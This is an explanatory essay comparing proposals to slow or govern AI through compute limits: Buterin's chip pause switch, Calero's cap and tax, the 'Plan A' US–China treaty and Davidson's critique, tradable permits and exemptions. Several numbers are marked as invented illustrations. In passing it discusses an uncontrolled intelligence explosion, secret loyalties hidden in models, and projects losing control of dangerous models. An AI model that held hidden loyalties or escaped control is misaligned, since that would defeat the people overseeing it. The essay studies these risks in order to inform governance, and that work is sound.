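With these invented figures, Buterin's rule would catch nearly every emergency but cause an unjustified shutdown about once every seven years. Each of these shutdowns would stop any hospital and bank systems that ran on industrial AI chips. Requiring two signatures would make unjustified shutdowns much rarer and still catch most emergencies.

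Buterin argues that his design would make it hard to exempt particular users, including armies. It would stop officials from simply letting the army leave its machines on, but a government could order chips without the component or find a way to disable it. Buterin proposes random inspections, which could focus on the few factories that make advanced chips.

A small exemption would matter much more during a pause. An army with 100,000 exempt H100-equivalents would have 0.6% of the world's 16 million. If a pause cut everyone else's compute by 99%, the army's share would rise to 39%.

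Public data centres would stop along with private ones, because the signatures can't favour any user, whether an army or a university. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer wouldn't keep even a hundredth of its chips running, since each chip either gets its signatures or doesn't. The remaining compute would mostly be consumer machines, older chips without the component, and hardware in countries that had stayed out. Volunteers could still train small models at home, and people could still run models they had already downloaded.

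The switch would take years to become useful. Engineers would first have to develop the component. Then, if the world's stock of chips tripled every year and every new industrial chip had the component, those chips would make up 90% of the stock after about two years and 99% after about four. Buterin wants a pause of one or two years, but nothing in the signature scheme would end it on time, and one body could extend it indefinitely by refusing to sign.

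He calls the idea a stopgap, because a laptop in five years can probably do whatever a supercomputer can do today. He would use the time to improve defences against hacking, pandemics and manipulation.

### Calero's cap and tax

Calero, who blogs as felipecalerof, proposed a more adjustable brake in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* in June 2026. It has three layers:

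- a yearly cap on the compute each company may use for research and development
- a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, starting high enough to spare small developers
- a cap on individual training runs, so that a company can't spend its whole allowance on one enormous model

Calero targets research because most improvements in methods come from it, and because final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate for one company. The cap is for harms that might arrive suddenly, such as a catastrophic misuse of AI, while the tax is for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. A company could earn a higher cap by showing a regulator that it could manage faster progress safely.

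Calero gives no tax rates, so the rates in this example are invented. A developer pays no tax on the first 10,000 H100s it uses for research, 10% of the rental price on the next 90,000, and 50% on the rest, up to a cap of 1 million. At $3 an hour, renting an H100 for a year costs about $26,000.

The leading company in the table uses half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet for research. The public project uses the 10 million GPU hours that Switzerland's supercomputing centre committed to Apertus and related models.

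| | Leading company | Mid-sized company | Public project |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s used for a year | 870,000 | 50,000 | About 1,140 |
| Rental cost | $22.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $30 million |
| Tax at 10% | $234 million | $104 million | $0 |
| Tax at 50% | $10 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Total tax as a share of rental cost | 45% | 8% | 0% |

A company with a fixed budget would use fewer chips. If the leader still spent $22.6 billion, including the tax, it could afford about 607,000 H100s, or 30% fewer. The mid-sized company could afford about 46,000. The leader would still have 13 times as many chips as the mid-sized company, down from 17 times.

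How the government spent the money could matter more. The leader would now pay about $6.8 billion in tax, enough to rent 263,000 H100s for a year, or 24 times as many as Alps has. Those are the same chips the leader gave up, so if public laboratories used them for the same kind of research, the tax would spread power without slowing AI. Calero suggests spending the revenue on reducing risks and helping society adapt, which would preserve the slowdown but do less for public development.

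Companies would try to avoid both the cap and the tax. A company could label research as customer service, although a regulator could check this by subtracting the compute customers used from the company's total. It could also avoid the tax by splitting into smaller firms, unless the law counted affiliates together. The cap applies only to companies, so a military laboratory could escape it unless the law covered government research too.

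Some central authority would have to set the rates and judge which companies deserved higher caps, and a corrupt one could reward its favourites. Calero worries that governments might use this power even when it wasn't the best tool, and suggests that limits could tighten automatically when certain warning signs appeared, or follow a schedule published in advance.

The cap would bind only the leaders, so more followers would catch up with them. That is good for competition, but Calero points out that it makes some risks worse.

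### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a scenario for the years to 2040 that the group recommends rather than predicts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it by ten years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips under the agreement and trace existing ones. The group thinks they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips would go to licensed data centres that auditors from both countries could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training models there, under a capability limit that both governments raised together.

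In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes how the plan would prevent one group from controlling the best AI. Companies would publish nearly everything that happened in their research data centres, including how they trained each model and what values they tried to give it, but conversations with customers would stay private. Outsiders could then look for secret loyalties, and developers in other countries could copy the leaders' methods. Kokotajlo compares this disclosure to listing ingredients on food packaging. He accepts that it wouldn't be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

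The plan would also change who has the hardware. The next table combines the shares and growth rates from *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson published by Forethought, and sets the world's total before the agreement at 100 units.

| | Before the agreement | In 2040 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 units (80%) | 350,000 units (35%) | About 4,400-fold |
| China | 8 units (8%) | 200,000 units (20%) | 25,000-fold |
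| Rest of the world | 12 units (12%) | 450,000 units (45%) | 37,500-fold |

The United States would lose more than half its share while its compute grew thousands of times over. Other countries would have far more hardware but little say over the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The plan also describes in much more detail how the two main governments would monitor each other than how they would settle a disagreement over what to allow.

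In the scenario, governments cap the growth of compute, let companies trade permits for it, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. The dividend reaches $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, but these figures depend on extraordinary economic growth. Kokotajlo argues that the dividend would spread economic power. It would also make most people dependent on a government payment, since only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

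Public laboratories would gain a lot from the published methods. They could also buy time in the research data centres and experiment on the newest models, which no outsider can do today. But they would have to work under inspection, and data centres serving customers would run only approved models. The plan would ban new open-weight models with advanced abilities, so a community could help develop an advanced model but could not distribute copies of it. Kokotajlo has said the plan could still work without this ban.

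AI chip rules would mostly not apply to home computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the rules mainly cover specialised AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

Monitoring could still become a tool of state power. Governments would have equipment in nearly every large AI data centre, and if they broke their promise of privacy, they could read much of what people asked AI to do.

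### Davidson's objection to Plan A

Davidson mainly worries about what would happen if the agreement failed. Under Plan A, governments hold back AI's ability to improve itself while companies keep building data centres. If someone then started an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly designs better AI, the AI would have far more hardware to run on.

The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. The table applies that estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement.

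| Year | Compute, compared with the start | Speed of the explosion | Time it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | One year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 625 times | About 14 hours |

Plan A proposes that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's new hardware. American companies would build in Mongolia and Chinese companies in Canada, within the rival country's reach. Chips would also need regular permission from the rival government to keep running. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would return to roughly the compute they had before it.

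Davidson doubts that either government could detect cheating and respond within days. Even a government that could respond in time might choose not to. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its data centres and join the race. To stop the Americans from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then could mean wiping out most of both economies.

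Spreading AI more widely would increase the danger, because more companies and countries would be able to start an intelligence explosion. Davidson also fears that Plan A would help China win a race if the agreement broke down, since China would have more than half as much compute as the United States instead of a tenth. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a global dictatorship.

He tentatively prefers to stop building chips and chip factories first, and to let AI improve slowly through better methods. Governments could allow more hardware later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres. One drawback is that better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

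His alternative would also do less for public and community projects. If construction stopped at the shares in the table, the United States would keep 80% of the world's compute, most of it owned by a few companies. A public laboratory could expand only by getting chips from someone who already had them.

The strength of Davidson's objection depends on what people learn during the delay. A very fast explosion would be less dangerous if researchers had already worked out how to make AI trustworthy, and Plan A would give them years to do that. Davidson remains sympathetic to the plan.

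Other people reject Plan A's premise that superintelligence is coming soon. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, grants that they should oppose the plan, because its drawbacks would bring them no benefit. He also quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI praising the plan's emphasis on transparency and wide access. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to dislike publishing their methods, and his team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%.

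A government could adopt parts of such a limit without a treaty. 80,000 Hours mentions a possible rule requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to cut its research compute in 2025 from 870,000 H100-equivalents to about 348,000. Customers would have gained the difference, although universities would still have had to pay to use it.

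### Who gets the permits, and who gets the money?

A government could also limit total compute and issue tradable permits for it, as some governments do for carbon emissions. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue for market-based schemes that reward efficiency, partly because the cost of compute has marginalised academics and smaller companies. Calero is less convinced by the comparison with carbon, because a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, while a calculation in a start-up's product is less risky than one used for frontier research.

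Who profits depends on how the government hands out the permits. Suppose it issues 1 million permits, each allowing the use of one H100 for a year, and companies will pay $13,000 per permit on top of the chip's rent.

- **Permits based on past use.** The five companies that own 71% of AI compute would get 710,000 permits free, worth $9.2 billion a year.
- **An auction.** The same companies would have to pay for their permits, and the government would collect $13 billion in total.

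Auctioning permits instead of giving them away changes who gets the money more than who gets the compute, and the same companies might end up running the same chips either way. A company that received a free permit would give up $13,000 by using it instead of selling it, so it would keep the permit only if it would also have bought one.

A purchase limit would do more for competition. If no company could hold more than 20% of the permits, including those held by its affiliates, at least five groups would share them. The government could also reserve 5% for public and community projects. That would be 50,000 permits, enough for a fleet more than four times the size of the Alps supercomputer.

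A reserved permit doesn't come with a chip, though. Renting 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.3 billion a year, so a public body without money, like California's CalCompute, couldn't use its share. Selling the other 950,000 permits would raise about $12.4 billion, more than nine times that rental cost. The law would have to commit part of that money to public compute, or a later government could spend it on something else. It would also have to forbid public bodies from selling their reserved permits, since a university short of cash might sell them to Google.

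Someone would still have to choose which projects received the reserved compute. If a minister chose, people running the projects might avoid criticising the minister. An independent research council could instead allocate most of the compute by merit and some by lottery among small groups that met basic requirements.

### Exemptions and guaranteed access

Most small developers would be better off with an exemption than with a reserved share, because they wouldn't have to apply for anything. The exemption should end gradually, so that a growing developer doesn't face a sudden large bill. Under the example tax, a developer's 10,001st chip would add only $2,600 to its yearly costs.

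Exempting organisations for being small is also safer than exempting them for being public. If universities were exempt, a company could pay one to run its experiments and keep the results to itself. A government that still wanted to exempt universities could require exempt projects to publish their findings, so that the company's competitors would benefit too.

Guaranteed access would help people who never train a model. If a limit left only a few companies with the best models, the law could require them to serve every customer on the same terms, let researchers study the models, and give notice before withdrawing one. A hospital could then rely on a model without fearing that the supplier would cut off its access to favour a partner.

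This would reduce a company's power over its customers, but the company would still choose what to train next and which requests to refuse. The guarantee would also need exceptions for dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking, and a company might use those exceptions to keep out competitors. An outside body could decide which exceptions were justified.

### Shared authority and end dates

Governments can divide authority so that no single office controls the whole system. A legislature might set the total amount of compute, an independent agency issue permits, a different agency inspect data centres, and courts hear appeals. An official who wanted to punish a company would then need help from people in other institutions, though this would be a weaker safeguard if one president could dismiss them all.

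Under Buterin's rule, the chips stop when the authorities disagree. If they kept running instead, companies would have more protection from officials, but officials would find it harder to stop a real threat.

An end date would keep an emergency power from becoming permanent by accident. A law could end the power after two years unless the legislature voted to renew it. Chip designers could also build an end date into Buterin's switch by making chips run without signatures after two years. No government could then extend the pause, even if the danger remained.

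When a cap has a fixed end date, companies also know how long to wait. If training runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, they could jump about 125-fold in size after a constant three-year cap, but about 16-fold if the cap had doubled every year. For this reason, Calero favours limits that rise over time. He adds that a short pause well before dangerous abilities appear might gain no useful time, because progress could speed up again just as those abilities came within reach.

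### Which goals conflict?

The table compares the four designs by how they would affect three dangers.

| Design | Dominance by companies | Dominance by a state | Spread of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's pause | Stops the leaders' industrial chips while it lasts | Low if it covers every army, high if one keeps a hidden fleet | Delays new models but leaves downloaded ones in use |
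| Calero's cap and tax | Slows the leaders' research but not their sales | Gives one regulator power over who may do more research | Slows the first dangerous model, but more developers catch up |
| Plan A | Shares the leaders' methods with competitors | Gives the United States and China most of the control | Restricts chips and weights but publishes methods |
| Davidson's hardware freeze | Preserves the current owners' share | Preserves the American lead | Keeps the number of large projects down, but methods may leak |

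None of the designs does well on all three criteria. Buterin's is best at treating companies and governments alike, provided that inspectors can find hidden chips, but it restricts public laboratories as much as everyone else. Calero's is the easiest to adapt for public and community projects, because officials can adjust the exemption and spend the revenue on compute, but the same flexibility lets them favour a company or an army. Reserved permits and approved safety cases carry the same risk, because officials could also use them to help undeserving projects.

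Wider access also makes dangerous models harder to contain. Suppose every project able to build one has a 1% chance each year of losing control of it or letting thieves copy it. The chance that at least one project fails in a given year is about 3% with three such projects and 26% with thirty. But three projects could much more easily agree to raise prices or withhold their models, and a government could take over three more easily than thirty.

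Publishing methods has a similar drawback. Kokotajlo's team guesses, very roughly, that secret projects would learn about two thirds of new methods under full transparency and 14% under the strictest secrecy. But secrecy that kept methods from a hidden weapons project would also keep them from the Swiss universities and make a secret loyalty easier to hide.

These conflicts are fairly mild while projects like Apertus and Covenant-72B stay far behind the leading models, because a government can exempt such projects and pay for their computing without adding much danger. If better methods later let exempt projects build something dangerous, officials would have to inspect them or accept the risk. Inspection would burden volunteers much more than it would burden a laboratory with one supercomputer.
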